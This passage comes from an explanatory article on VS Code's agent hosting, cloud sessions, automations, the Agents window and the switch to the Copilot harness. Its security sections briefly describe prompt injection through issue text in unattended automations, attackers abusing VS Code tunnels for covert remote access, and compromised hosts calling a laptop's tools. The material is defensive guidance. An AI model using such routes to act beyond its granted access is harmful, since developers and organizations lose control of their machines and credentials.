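A different standard, the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), is closer to LSP in purpose. Zed, which makes a code editor, created it, and JetBrains supports it. ACP's *Introduction* argues, much as Microsoft once did for LSP, that without a standard each editor needs a custom integration for each agent. ACP connects one client to one agent. Microsoft's *AHP and the Agent Client Protocol* describes the two protocols as complementary, because clients use AHP to reach a host and the host can use ACP to reach its agents.

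The division may not stay that clear. A preview of ACP's second version adds background work, subagents, and rules for replaying messages and retrying, according to Agent Client Protocol's *ACP v2 is available in Preview*. AHP addresses some of the same problems. A company whose editor already supports ACP might prefer to wait for those features rather than adopt a second protocol from a competitor.

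LSP became important because many editors and language communities adopted it, and there is little sign yet of similar adoption for AHP. In June, Microsoft's *Implementations* listed only one server, VS Code's own. The clients were VS Code, Microsoft's five programming libraries and AHPX, a command-line program whose maker wasn't named. No company outside Microsoft and GitHub appeared on the list. It is four months older than version 1.0, so newer projects may be missing. Outside developers also had good reason to hold back then, because Microsoft was still warning them in its *Specification Overview* to expect breaking changes.

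It is fairly easy to try building a client. The command `code agent host` starts a host, and Microsoft provides libraries for Rust, TypeScript, Kotlin, Go and Swift. A client has to handle sessions and chats, but other parts, such as terminals and sets of file changes, are optional. One client can connect to several hosts, so a team could build a small page that shows which agents on its five test machines are waiting for approval, without having to build an editor.

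### Who can connect, and what they can do

A host started with `code agent host` accepts connections only from the same machine by default, and it requires the client to present a secret called a connection token. Connecting to a remote host over SSH uses the machine's usual SSH login. Dev tunnels require a GitHub or Microsoft account by default, and someone connecting from a browser must sign in with the account that owns the tunnel. AHP also has a message, listed in Microsoft's *Common Types*, for notifying a client when it needs to authenticate.

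A developer can set up a tunnel that doesn't require an account, but Microsoft advises against it. Anyone who found the tunnel's address could start agent sessions on the machine. If the developer had also turned on automatic approval, those sessions could run commands with the developer's credentials.

A client that connects can use the host's supported sessions, tools and project files, so giving a colleague access to watch the discount fix also gives them access to the other sessions on that machine. The June draft of AHP includes requests to read, write, move and delete files. VS Code's security guide describes clients that connect through a GitHub account, including phones, as having the access of a "trusted owner". A stolen laptop that is still signed in can therefore endanger the remote machine.

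The remote machine can also endanger the laptop. On the Visual Studio Marketplace, Microsoft warns users of its Remote-SSH extension that a compromised remote machine could run code on their computer. The Agents window connects to remote hosts differently, but it also lets the host send tool calls to the client. An attacker who controlled the host could presumably call any tools the laptop had made available, such as a browser in which the developer is logged in to the shop.

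An intruder can also set up a VS Code tunnel to get remote access through Microsoft's servers, and the traffic can look like a programmer's normal work. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attack methods, covers tunneling through code editors in its entry *Remote Access Tools*. MITRE advises defenders to watch for a file named `code_tunnel.json` and for connections to Microsoft's tunnel addresses. A company that blocks those addresses also stops its own developers from reaching agents through tunnels, though they can still use SSH.

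Disconnecting a client or turning off remote access doesn't stop an agent that is already working. The developer has to stop the task in its session, then check for background commands that are still running. If the developer approved a tool for the whole session, that approval can still apply when they resume the session after closing the window. Closing the window used to be a crude but effective way to stop an agent. Now, if a developer closes the project because the agent is deleting the wrong files, the agent may keep deleting them.

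## Cloud sessions and control from a phone

An agent on a remote machine can keep working while the developer's laptop is off, but someone has to rent that machine, set it up and update it. In a cloud session, GitHub provides the machine. In GitHub's example, a developer starts a session from a phone during the team's morning meeting, steers it from VS Code at a desk and checks it on github.com at lunch.

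### From the phone to VS Code to github.com

If the developer hears about the failing discount test in the meeting and types the prompt into GitHub Mobile, GitHub creates a temporary Linux environment with its own copy of the shop's repository. The harness runs there, so the agent reads, edits and tests that copy. GitHub also stores the conversation. The phone only shows the session and sends messages to it.

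At the desk, the developer opens the same session in VS Code and asks for a second test, for an order of exactly $100. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, Copilot acts on a message like this after finishing its current tool call, and each message uses AI credits. The code, the conversation and the computation are all still in GitHub's cloud. The laptop may also have a copy of the shop's repository, but the agent isn't working on that copy, so its discount file still contains the mistaken "less than".

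At lunch, the developer signs in to github.com from any browser, reads the session's log and looks at the changes. The work is still in the cloud, so the laptop can be off. The developer could also continue in Copilot CLI from a terminal, where cloud sessions are listed next to local ones. The fix reaches the laptop only after someone merges it, usually through a pull request, and the developer downloads the updated code.

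### Setting up a cloud session

To start a cloud session from VS Code, the developer selects "Cloud" in the chat or the Agents window and chooses a GitHub repository. The developer can then answer the agent's approval requests and review its changes in VS Code, according to Releasebot's copy of the 1.144 notes. Cloud sessions use the Copilot harness, so developers who prefer the Claude or Codex harness have to run it elsewhere.

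The cloud environment doesn't receive uncommitted changes from the developer's laptop. If the discount function is half rewritten there, the developer has to commit the new version and push it (upload the commit to GitHub) before the agent can work on it. The developer can't attach the file to the chat instead, because VS Code's file chooser offers only images in cloud sessions.

Developers also cannot move a local conversation to the cloud. VS Code's guide to managing sessions tells them to start a separate cloud session instead. They then have to explain the problem again, or ask the local agent for a summary to paste into the new session.

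When a developer stops a cloud session, GitHub saves a snapshot of its files and unfinished work, and restores them when the developer resumes. Deleting the session permanently deletes the snapshot too, as GitHub warned in June. The service controls how long an environment lasts, according to Microsoft's *Build with AI in VS Code*. It is therefore sensible to have the agent push its commits before leaving a session alone for long.

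Cloud sessions require a paid Copilot plan, and an organization's policies can block them. In August, access was off by default for organizations, according to GitHub's *Enabling or disabling cloud sandboxes for your organization or enterprise*, so a developer with a Business subscription may not be able to follow GitHub's example until an owner changes the policy. The environment runs Linux, so an agent can't use it to test a program that needs Windows or macOS.

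GitHub already had a cloud agent, which runs on GitHub Actions, its service for automated jobs such as testing each new commit. With cloud sessions turned on, new sessions in the Agents window use the new environments instead, according to Microsoft's *Choose an agent harness*. Some of GitHub's rules for the older agent are different. By default, anyone with access to the repository can see its sessions, and users can archive them but not delete them. It isn't clear which sharing rule applies to new sessions from VS Code, so it's safer to assume that colleagues can read them.

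### Sessions that begin in Slack or Teams

Developers can also start a cloud session in a direct message to GitHub's Copilot app in Slack or Microsoft Teams, then continue it in VS Code or any of the other clients. For example, if a customer's complaint about a discount arrives in Slack, the developer can ask the agent to investigate there and read its changes in the editor.

In August, GitHub announced that mentioning @GitHub in a team conversation starts a shared session that colleagues can follow and guide together. In the Universe entry, GitHub promises that people can continue a session in other clients if it began in a direct message, but doesn't promise this for sessions that began in a channel. A team that starts one in a channel should check that it appears in VS Code before relying on it.

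### Controlling one's own computer from a phone

GitHub Mobile can also control an agent on the developer's own machine. The agent uses the project folder on that machine, including uncommitted changes, and the tools installed there. For example, it could test the shop against a database that is accessible only from the office network. The developer doesn't pay GitHub for a cloud machine, but the model still uses credits.

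The machine has to stay awake and online with its Agent Host running, because the phone can't wake it.

GitHub released an earlier form of phone control in May. *Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available* (GitHub, 2026) describes how a developer could start a session at the computer, then use a phone to follow it, change its plan, answer permission requests or stop it. A `/keep-alive` command helped keep the machine awake. The Universe version makes the whole machine available, so the developer can also start a new task from the phone.

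In November, VS Code's guide to remote sessions still did not include `code agent host --github-environment`, the command that Suttie found only in GitHub's changelog. Developers following the guide instead open the "Remote Connections" menu, marked with an antenna, and choose "GitHub Environments". This registers the machine with the developer's GitHub account, and supported clients signed in to that account can then find it. The command probably does the same thing, but the menu is better documented.

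Despite the name, "GitHub Environments" are the developer's own machines, not the ones GitHub provides for cloud sessions. The available actions differ by client. A developer can also share a machine that VS Code reaches over SSH. They would then be able to use a phone to access the Azure virtual machine Suttie recommends for long jobs, without leaving the laptop on.

Even when the work stays on the user's own machine, VS Code copies session activity to GitHub to provide the list of sessions and their history. The conversation isn't end-to-end encrypted, so GitHub could technically read it. A company that keeps a project off GitHub for confidentiality should consider this before allowing phone control.

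### Automations in the cloud and on a local machine

An automation is a saved prompt that starts a new session on a schedule or after an event. GitHub introduced cloud automations in June, on github.com and in the Copilot app. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) gives examples such as labeling new issues (bug reports or feature requests), trying to fix failing tests each night, and drafting weekly release notes. Version 1.144 let developers create and manage these automations in VS Code, as a preview feature that is on by default.

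Suppose the shop's team wants an agent to investigate every complaint about discounts. A developer writes the prompt, chooses the repository and sets the automation to run when someone adds the label "discount" to an issue. Other filters can limit an automation to certain assignees or to pull requests that change certain files.

The developer then chooses which tools the agent can use. None are selected by default, according to Microsoft's *Create and manage agent automations*. To investigate a complaint, the agent needs to read the code and comment on the issue, but it doesn't need to edit files. Limiting the tools matters because nobody is watching the agent, and the text of an issue could contain a prompt injection. The developer can also let people without write access to the repository trigger the automation, but this allows more people to give the agent text to read.

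An automation belongs to either one person or the repository, and nobody can change this later. With a personal automation, the agent acts as the developer who created it, and only that developer can see or edit the definition, though colleagues may be able to read its run logs. With a repository automation, the agent acts as Copilot. Anyone who can read the repository can see the definition, and anyone with write access can edit or run it. This lets the team maintain the discount automation while its creator is away, but a careless edit by one person changes what the agent does for everyone.

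Local automations suit tasks that need the developer's own files or tools.

| | Local automation | Cloud automation |
|---|---|---|
| What must stay on | The machine, plus its Agent Host or, for some agents, a VS Code window | Nothing on the developer's side |
| Schedule | Hourly, daily, weekly or custom | Daily or weekly |
| Can start after an issue or pull request event | No | Yes |
| Project | A local folder, or none | A private repository on GitHub |
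| Limits on the agent | The permission settings of the chosen agent | A list of allowed tools |
| Custom agents and local MCP servers | Available if the chosen agent supports them | Not available |
| End date | Optional | Not available |
| Sharing | Export of the prompt and schedule as a file | Ownership by the repository |

Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.145* added custom schedules a week after Universe. They use cron, a notation in which `0 9,17 * * MON-FRI` means 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays. If the computer is asleep at the scheduled time, VS Code may run the task once when it wakes, but isn't guaranteed to make up every missed run.

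Cloud schedules don't have that problem, but they use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). If a London team sets a daily run for 9 a.m. in July, GitHub stores it as 8:00 UTC, and when the clocks go back in October, the agent starts at 8 a.m. local time.

A developer can also easily leave a cloud automation running by mistake. Turning off the automation settings in VS Code hides the controls but doesn't stop the schedule, which has no end date. The developer has to disable or delete the automation itself. Disabling it prevents future runs, but a run already in progress continues until it finishes or someone stops it.

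Microsoft recommends checking a manual run before turning on a schedule. VS Code has no "Run now" button for automations that respond to events, so the team would first test the discount prompt in a separate manual automation. At Universe, GitHub also announced that automations can propose improvements to themselves based on earlier results. An owner who accepts a proposed change should test the automation again, since the new prompt may change what the agent does.

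Organizations can block automations too. In June, GitHub's documentation listed both automations and the cloud agent they use as enabled by default, but GitHub announced that month that an administrator had to enable the cloud agent for Business and Enterprise customers. Administrators should check the setting, because if the policy allows automations, any user with write access to a repository can create one.

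### Cost

GitHub charges for the machine behind a cloud session in addition to the AI credits for the model. The price is $0.000024 per second of running time, plus $0.000003 per second for each gibibyte (GiB, about a billion bytes) of memory. GitHub's example is a session that runs for ten minutes with 4 GiB:

`600 × $0.000024 + 600 × 4 × $0.000003 = $0.0216`

At that rate an hour costs about 13 cents. GitHub charges from the start of the session until someone stops or deletes it, including time spent waiting for an approval. A session that stayed active for eight hours overnight would cost just over a dollar. GitHub charges half a cent per GiB per month to store a stopped session's snapshot. For most coding tasks, the model will probably cost much more than the machine.

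Each GitHub plan includes some computing time, which cloud sessions share with GitHub Actions jobs in private repositories. A team that uses cloud sessions heavily could therefore run out of the included time it also needs for automated tests. Once that time runs out, GitHub charges for further use, or blocks cloud sessions if the account has no valid payment method.

The repository's owner pays for the machine that runs a cloud session, so a company pays when an employee starts a session in its repository. A budget for AI credits doesn't limit these charges. An administrator who wants a limit has to set a separate budget for cloud environments.

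### Reliability

A cloud session depends on GitHub rather than on the developer's laptop. GitHub had eight incidents that degraded its services in October 2026, according to Oleksy (2026) in *GitHub availability report*. Oleksy's September report lists two incidents, the August report five and the July report eight.

These figures don't show a steady decline in reliability, and they don't closely follow the growth in agents' work. September had the fewest incidents of the four months despite the surge in agents' pull requests. Monthly counts are also a crude measure, because one incident might slow a single service for ten minutes while another might stop most of the site for hours.

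The counts cover GitHub as a whole, so they don't measure how often a cloud session fails or loses work. October's total includes only four days of the new cloud sessions in the editor, and GitHub has published no separate failure rate for them. For now, a team could try the new sessions on tasks it could redo without much trouble, and keep a way to work locally when GitHub is down.

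## The Agents window: running several agents at once

A developer may have one agent working on a laptop, another on a remote machine and a third in the cloud. The Agents window lists all the agents' sessions in one place and has tools for reviewing their work.

### From a list to a window

Microsoft's *VS Code Wrapped* traces the Agents window to Agent HQ, the combined list of sessions from late 2025. That list was one panel in an editor built around the developer's open project, whereas the Agents window is separate. It reached the Stable build as a preview in May 2026, according to GitHub (2026). Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with the New Agents Window in VS Code 1.120* (2026) reported that month that the window let users move between sessions in different projects without opening each project in its own window.

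Microsoft's *Use the Agents window* describes a layout with sessions grouped by project on the left, the conversation in the middle, and the project's files, the agent's changes and a browser on the right. To start a session, the developer chooses a project and an environment, such as their own computer, a remote machine or GitHub's cloud. A question unrelated to any project can go in a "quick chat".

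A session can also contain further conversations, which Microsoft calls nested sessions. Suppose an agent has fixed the shop's discount function, and the developer wants a second agent to check the fix for mistakes. The developer can start a nested session, which appears under the original in the list. According to VS Code's guide to managing sessions, it begins with a blank conversation, so the second agent doesn't inherit the first one's reasoning, but it works in the same folder by default. An experimental setting lets the two conversations use different harnesses, so Claude Code can review what Copilot wrote.

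Sharing a folder works well when the second agent only reads. If both agents edit, one can overwrite the other's work, because separate conversations don't give each agent its own copy of the files.

### Two agents in one repository

Suppose the developer wants agent A to reorganize the shop's discount function and agent B to add free shipping for orders that still cost at least $150 after the discount. The developer starts two sessions and chooses "Branch" or "New Worktree" for each. A branch is a separate line of changes in a repository's history. With "Branch", the agent edits the developer's current folder. With "New Worktree", the agent gets its own folder and branch, and the developer's files stay as they are.

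A new worktree contains only committed files, so it lacks the developer's uncommitted edits and any files the project tells Git to ignore, such as installed code libraries and local settings. The shop may not run without the ignored files, so each agent first has to install the libraries, or the developer can have VS Code copy chosen ignored files into every new worktree.

Microsoft's *Delegate two tasks without mixing their changes* recommends that the developer run the existing tests, then start both agents from the same commit. Each agent gets a written brief listing the files it may edit and the results that would show the task is complete. The developer reviews each agent's changes separately and merges them one at a time, testing after each merge. This procedure is a lot of work for two small changes, but it guards against problems that worktrees don't prevent.

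Some of these problems arise while the agents are still working, because the two folders are on the same computer. If both agents start the shop on the same network port, the second attempt will probably fail. If both use the same test database, agent A might delete the orders that agent B is counting. A worktree also doesn't restrict what an agent can reach on the machine or online. The agent's permissions and any sandbox determine that.

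Other problems appear when the agents' changes are merged. If each agent added a different line at the end of the shop's settings file, Git reports a conflict and someone has to decide what the file should contain. Changes in different files that don't work together are harder to notice than these conflicts.

For example, the discount function might take an order's total and return the new price, so $200 becomes $180. Agent A changes it to return the amount taken off, $20, and updates all the code that uses it. Agent B, starting from the old version, writes shipping code that calls the function and checks whether the result is at least $150. In B's worktree the function returns $180, so shipping is free. Both agents' tests pass, and Git merges the branches without a conflict. In the merged code the function returns $20, so the customer has to pay for shipping. B's test would catch the mistake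 if someone ran it again after the merge.

### Reviewing and discarding changes

The "Changes" panel has four views. "Branch" shows everything that differs from the base branch, "Session" shows the edits made in that session, and "Last Turn" shows those from the agent's latest turn. The fourth, "Uncommitted", used to be the only view where a developer could discard changes. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.143* extended the "Discard Changes" command to the other three, and its effect depends on the view.

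Suppose the discount file in a worktree has been edited three times. In its first turn, the agent corrected the comparison. The developer then manually added a line that rounds prices to the nearest cent. In its second turn, the agent raised the discount threshold from $100 to $120.

| View | What "Discard Changes" does to the file | What remains of the three edits |
|---|---|---|
| Last Turn | Reverses the edits from the agent's latest turn | The corrected comparison and the rounding |
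| Session | Reverses all of the session's edits | The rounding |
| Branch | Restores the version from before the branch split off | Nothing |

A developer who wants to remove only the agent's work should avoid the "Branch" view, because the command also removes their own edits there. If the branch added the file, the command deletes it.

The "Commit" button skips the automatic checks that many teams have Git run before each commit, for instance to catch passwords in the code. Creating a pull request from the Agents window with uncommitted changes skips them too. Teams that rely on the checks have to run them separately.

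### Disk space and cleanup

Worktrees share the repository's history, but each has its own copy of the project's files, plus any libraries the agent installs. If the shop takes up 500 MB with its libraries, ten forgotten worktrees take up 5 GB.

Version 1.143 added an experimental cleanup tool, which developers open with the command "Chat: Open Worktree Cleanup". It lists inactive worktrees with their branches and estimated sizes. Normal cleanup commits any unfinished changes to the session's branch before removing the folder, so the developer can restore the session later. It doesn't save ignored files, so a settings file that exists only in that worktree is lost. The "Force Remove" option permanently discards uncommitted changes and can remove a worktree that another session is using.

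Developers can turn on a reminder that appears when inactive worktrees take up at least 5 GiB or when 20 of them qualify for cleanup. They can also have VS Code clean up automatically after a chosen number of days, for which Microsoft recommends 15. Automatic cleanup is off by default and covers only sessions with a merged pull request and no related pull requests still open.

### How many agents one person can review

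With worktrees, a developer can run many agents at once, but someone still has to check the results. The numbers in this example are invented. Each agent works for 30 minutes on a task, then waits while the developer spends 10 minutes reviewing the result. In every 40 minutes, each agent therefore takes up 10 minutes of the developer's time, so four agents occupy one reviewer completely:

`(30 + 10) ÷ 10 = 4`

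The developer can review six results an hour. A fifth agent would only make the queue longer, and faster agents wouldn't raise the hourly total. If each task took 15 minutes, three agents would be enough to fill the developer's time. Cutting the review to five minutes would double the total to twelve and let the developer keep up with seven agents. The developer also has to write prompts, answer questions and send some work back, so the limit may be lower than four agents.

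An experimental feature called agent merge has the agent respond to review comments, fix failed checks and resolve conflicts on a pull request, after which the agent can merge it. Turning on the feature also switches the session to Autopilot, so the developer has less control over individual actions.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The researchers studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

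AI may not account for all of this. Developers started using the tools at different times, so He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output with that of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. This could be too low, because the comparison leaves out anything that helped everyone at once, such as AI review. It could also be too high, because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools. Two other methods gave much smaller estimates for the effect of starting to use AI.

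The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing code rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. In terms of the invented example, the company ran more than four agents by shortening or skipping the ten-minute review.

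This didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. But these measures could miss faults that take months to appear and code that has become harder to maintain. The company also had favorable conditions, including no limit on its developers' AI budgets. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance.

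The study doesn't show whether the Agents window would make review easier. The developers used Claude Code and Cursor, a competing editor, and the data ended a month before the window reached the Stable build.

Review was also less common among the heaviest users of agents in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed 2,135 repositories and found that someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, but less than 30% of those from developers running fleets of agents. The rate for this group was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so these developers already worked with less review than others. Some may also read their agents' code carefully themselves, which the study doesn't count as a review.

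### More code, but few more releases

Even a merged change may never reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted AI tools. The researchers matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many developers in the same year could have been using AI undetected. With autocomplete and agents combined, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases (packaged versions of the software) by 30%.

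Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They fitted a model with two main numbers. The first, 0.75, means that 1% more input from the previous stage raises a stage's output by about 0.75%. The second, 0.25, measures how easily extra input can replace human work, and any value below 1 means that it does so poorly. With these numbers, even an unlimited supply of code could raise the next stage's output by only about 59% if the human effort there stayed the same:

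`(1 − 0.75)^(0.25 ÷ (0.25 − 1)) ≈ 1.59`

The researchers fitted the model to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Agents also help with later stages, and their users' commits and pull requests increased more than the model predicted. The limit could therefore rise as agents do more of the review and release work.

The study includes Copilot's agent mode, but it doesn't separate VS Code from other editors. Developers who adopted agent mode made 43% more commits. Their releases rose by 1.3%, with a margin of error that runs from a 15% fall to a 17% rise. These developers adopted agent mode in 2025, before the Agents window existed, so the study doesn't measure the window's effect. It also covers only public repositories, and many companies deliver software without publishing a release on GitHub.

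### Inbox mode

On November 11, two weeks after Universe, Microsoft added an experimental Inbox mode that groups sessions by status, according to its *Visual Studio Code 1.146*. Sessions that need the developer's attention appear at the top, whichever project they belong to, followed by groups for sessions that are working, ready to merge, on hold or done. The mode is off by default. After enabling it in the settings, the developer selects "Inbox Mode" in the "Grouping" menu of the sessions list.

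Inbox mode could save a good deal of waiting. If an agent asks a question five minutes into a task while the developer is busy with another project, the agent may sit idle for the next half hour. Inbox mode lets the developer see the question sooner, though reviewing the finished work still takes as long as before.

The developer can also put a session on hold, snooze it or dismiss it. Dismissing a session moves it to the "Done" group but doesn't stop the agent, so a session listed there may still be running and using credits.

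## The Copilot harness becomes the default

Microsoft made the Copilot harness the default for new sessions in version 1.143, replacing the Local harness, which it had written only for the editor. Three weeks later, it announced that it would remove the Local harness.

### What a harness controls

In May, when the Local harness was still the default, *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) described the work that goes into a harness. Part of that work is choosing which project details to include in each model call, such as which files are open. If the shop's developer has the discount file open and the harness includes that detail, the model can go straight to the file instead of having to search for it.

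The harness also determines which tools a model gets and how to describe them, and the best setup varies by model. According to Kasper, VS Code gave Claude models an editing tool that replaces one passage of text with another, while GPT models got one that applies a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. Gemini models needed reminders to call tools instead of describing what they would do. Even two versions of Claude Sonnet got different instructions.

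When a tool call fails, the model receives information about the failure only through the harness. Suppose the model tries to replace a line that the developer has just rewritten. If the harness reports that the old text is no longer there, the model can read the file again and retry. A vaguer error might lead it to repeat the same call.

A turn normally ends when the model replies without calling a tool, but the harness can change that. VS Code's harness limits the number of tool calls and checks between calls whether the developer has canceled. It also runs stop hooks, which are custom checks that can make the agent continue. The shop's team could write one that runs every test and keeps the agent working while any test fails.

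A Claude model, for example, may therefore find different files, recover from different errors and stop at different points in Copilot's harness than in Claude Code.

### How Microsoft tests its harness

Kasper's team built VSC-Bench, a set of tests, because public benchmarks mostly cover fixing known bugs and solving terminal puzzles. Each test starts VS Code in a container, opens a project and sends the agent one or more prompts. The team checks whether the solution is correct and measures how long the agent took and how many tokens it used. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and they largely determine the cost.

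Kasper's chart covers 40 runs across eight combinations of model and reasoning effort. The "xhigh" effort setting used more tokens than "high" but solved slightly fewer tasks. Kasper suggests that extra thinking may have stopped helping by that point. But with an average of only five runs per combination, the slight difference could also be chance. The chart compares models and effort settings, so it can't show whether one harness is better than another.

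The team also uses benchmarks to measure whether a change to the harness makes the agent better or worse. When someone adds a certain label to a pull request, an automated system builds that version of the agent, runs the benchmarks and posts a link to the results. The analysis stays in a private repository, so people outside Microsoft can't check the findings.

### One harness for several products

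In the spring, VS Code ran both Local and Copilot CLI sessions, so features such as the permission levels GitHub added in March had to work in both. Microsoft ended this duplication by moving the editor to the Copilot SDK, which Copilot CLI already used. Because Microsoft didn't merge the two harnesses, Local features that the Copilot harness lacked had to be rebuilt, and some were still missing when the default changed.

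Microsoft had already begun the same move in Copilot's plugin for JetBrains editors. In June, Microsoft announced in *GitHub Copilot for JetBrains is moving to Copilot CLI* (2026) that it would remove the plugin's own local harness, and promised greater consistency and faster delivery of new features. The replacement was generally available by late August, according to GitHub's *Copilot harness generally available in Copilot for JetBrains* (2026).

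The Copilot SDK was previously called the GitHub Copilot SDK (Collier, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot harness in Foundry*). On the first day of Universe, Microsoft brought a harness built on the SDK to Foundry, its service for companies that build their own agents. The software that runs an agent in VS Code is now the basis for agents that may have nothing to do with programming.

GitHub promises developers "more consistent agent behavior" across VS Code, Copilot CLI and the desktop app. Copilot's code review and cloud sessions also use the harness. An improvement to the shared loop, and presumably a bug in it, can reach all of these products.

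Microsoft warns that the products may still differ in their tools, models, permissions and customizations, and that not all personal settings synchronize. A developer who fixes the discount test in VS Code and then repeats the task in the terminal could get a different result, for instance because an extension's tool is available only in the editor.

GitHub also made Copilot CLI easier to install. On Windows, it is now an option in the VS Code installer. On macOS, developers can install it when they add VS Code to their path, which lets them open the editor from a terminal. On Linux, they run `copilot`.

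### Copilot Memory

Version 1.144 connected the Copilot harness to Copilot Memory, a cloud service that Copilot CLI, the cloud agent and code review also use. The agent recalls relevant memories when a session starts and saves new ones as it works. JetBrains users had received Copilot Memory in August, according to GitHub (2026).

There are two kinds of memory. A repository fact, such as "the shop applies discounts before adding shipping", is available to everyone with access to the repository. A user preference, such as short commit messages, applies to one developer across repositories. Microsoft suggests stating the scope when asking the agent to remember something.

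Shared facts mean a team doesn't have to explain the same rule in every session, but a wrong fact can mislead colleagues' agents. If an agent saves a $120 discount threshold from an experiment that the developer later abandons, a colleague's agent might change working code to match it. Copilot Memory is on by default, subject to the user's settings and the organization's policies. Developers can review and delete their memories on GitHub.

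### What happens to existing customizations

Microsoft says in the 1.144 release notes that developers can write customizations once and use them across Copilot's products. This applies to customizations in the new format. Cornelißen (2026) explained in *VS Code schaltet Local Harness im Februar ab*, on the German site KIberblick, that those written for the Local harness may need work first.

Developers can find a "Migrations" area through the command "Chat: Open Customizations". In the table, a skill is a set of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs it, and a hook is a script that runs at a set point in a session.

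| Customization | What changes in the Copilot harness |
|---|---|
| Prompt files, which hold reusable prompts | The harness doesn't load them. Migration turns them into skills but drops their choice of agent, model and tools. |
| Custom agents | They belong in `.github/agents` for a team or `~/.copilot/agents` for one person. Some tool names change, such as `runSubagent` to `task`. |
| Tool sets, which group tools under one name | Microsoft has deprecated them. Each custom agent lists its tools instead. |
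| Hooks | Migration doesn't convert them automatically. |
| MCP servers | Prompts for input and secrets saved in the editor don't carry over. |

Prompt files lose their tool lists when they are migrated. Suppose the shop's team has a prompt file for investigating complaints that lets the agent read files but not edit them. Migration would keep the instructions but remove this limit, so the team would have to set it again, for example in a custom agent.

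The original and migrated files also don't stay in sync. If one developer updates the old prompt while a colleague uses the new skill, their agents will follow different instructions. Microsoft's transition guide recommends a pilot project with backups, according to Cornelißen.

Conversations are easier to move. In a Local session, the developer selects Copilot as the new target, and VS Code carries over the history and context. The available tools and permissions may change. The developer can't hand the conversation back, because Copilot sessions can't make handoffs.

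### Long waits and the missing Undo button

On October 14, Microsoft said it was gradually making the Copilot harness the default because of "overwhelmingly positive" feedback. Until then, developers had to choose it from a menu, so most of the feedback came from people who had wanted to try it. The same release restored Ask, a built-in agent that answers questions without editing anything. Microsoft had left Ask out of the Copilot harness, and users wanted it back.

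Some users waited a long time for the chat to respond, partly because some MCP servers never finished loading their tools. A harness has to know which tools exist before it can offer them to the model, so a single stuck server, such as the one for the shop's issue tracker, could delay an unrelated request. Microsoft reduced these delays in version 1.143. In 1.145, it made long conversations smoother to reopen and scroll through, in part by displaying terminal output only when the developer reveals it. The release notes don't give before-and-after timings for either change.

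The other main complaint was about reviewing edits. In the Local harness, developers could go through an agent's changes in the editor and keep or undo each one. The Copilot harness lacked those controls when it became the default.

Microsoft restored them in stages through the working set, a list above the chat box of files with edits to review. In 1.143, developers could turn on an experimental version with a "Keep" button for each file. The edits are already on disk, so "Keep" only marks them as reviewed and removes the file from the list. The file returns if the agent changes it again. This first version had no "Undo" button, so developers could not use it to reject edits.

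A week later, version 1.144 added "Undo" and controls inside the editor for individual changes. If the agent corrects the discount comparison but also renames a variable unnecessarily, the developer can keep the first edit and undo the second. Microsoft also turned the working set on by default.

Version 1.145 fixed two problems with the Copilot harness. Files on remote machines and in Dev Containers now open on the correct host, and the working set correctly tracks edits when several tool calls change the same file at once.

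The working set still doesn't include changes made through terminal commands, according to Releasebot's copy of the 1.144 notes. If the agent uses its editing tool to fix the discount function, then runs a command that replaces "discount" with "rebate" in forty other files, the working set lists only the first file. A developer who reviews only that list will miss the other forty, so it is safer to check Git's list of changes before committing. Git can still miss files that the project tells it to ignore.

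### The decision to remove the Local harness

Microsoft deprecated the Local harness in version 1.146 on November 11. Developers can use it until February 2027, but it will get no new features. A week earlier, version 1.145 had already removed the harness's tools for installing extensions, running VS Code commands and setting up new projects.

Brigit Murtaugh presented the decision as guided by data and user feedback in a November 18 post on Microsoft's blog, "The Copilot harness: Building on a shared foundation". Microsoft gives several reasons for the change in the release notes. One shared harness helps keep the Copilot products aligned, and sessions can continue in the background and appear in both VS Code windows. The Copilot harness also enforces an organization's rules on sandboxes and permissions, which the Local harness doesn't.

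These are good reasons for Microsoft to maintain one harness instead of two, and the last should matter to companies. But they are little evidence of whether an agent fixes more bugs in the new harness. The release notes covering the move, from 1.142 to 1.146, include no comparison of success rates, speed or token use. A comparison would be useful because, according to Kasper, Microsoft had adjusted the Local harness's prompts and tools for each model over many months, and that work doesn't automatically carry over to a new harness.

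Some users asked Microsoft to offer the old Local harness as an optional extension, in an issue on VS Code's GitHub repository that Cornelißen reported on in mid-November. They found the Copilot harness slower and missed file-by-file review and support for workspaces with several repositories. The VS Code team replied that it would use the feedback to improve the Copilot harness, but it didn't respond to the request for an extension.

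An issue like this attracts people with a problem, so it doesn't show how common the problems are. But it suggests the repairs hadn't satisfied everyone, since file-by-file review was on the list even though "Keep" and "Undo" had returned almost three weeks earlier. Some of the complaints may predate 1.144, or the new controls may still fall short of the old ones.

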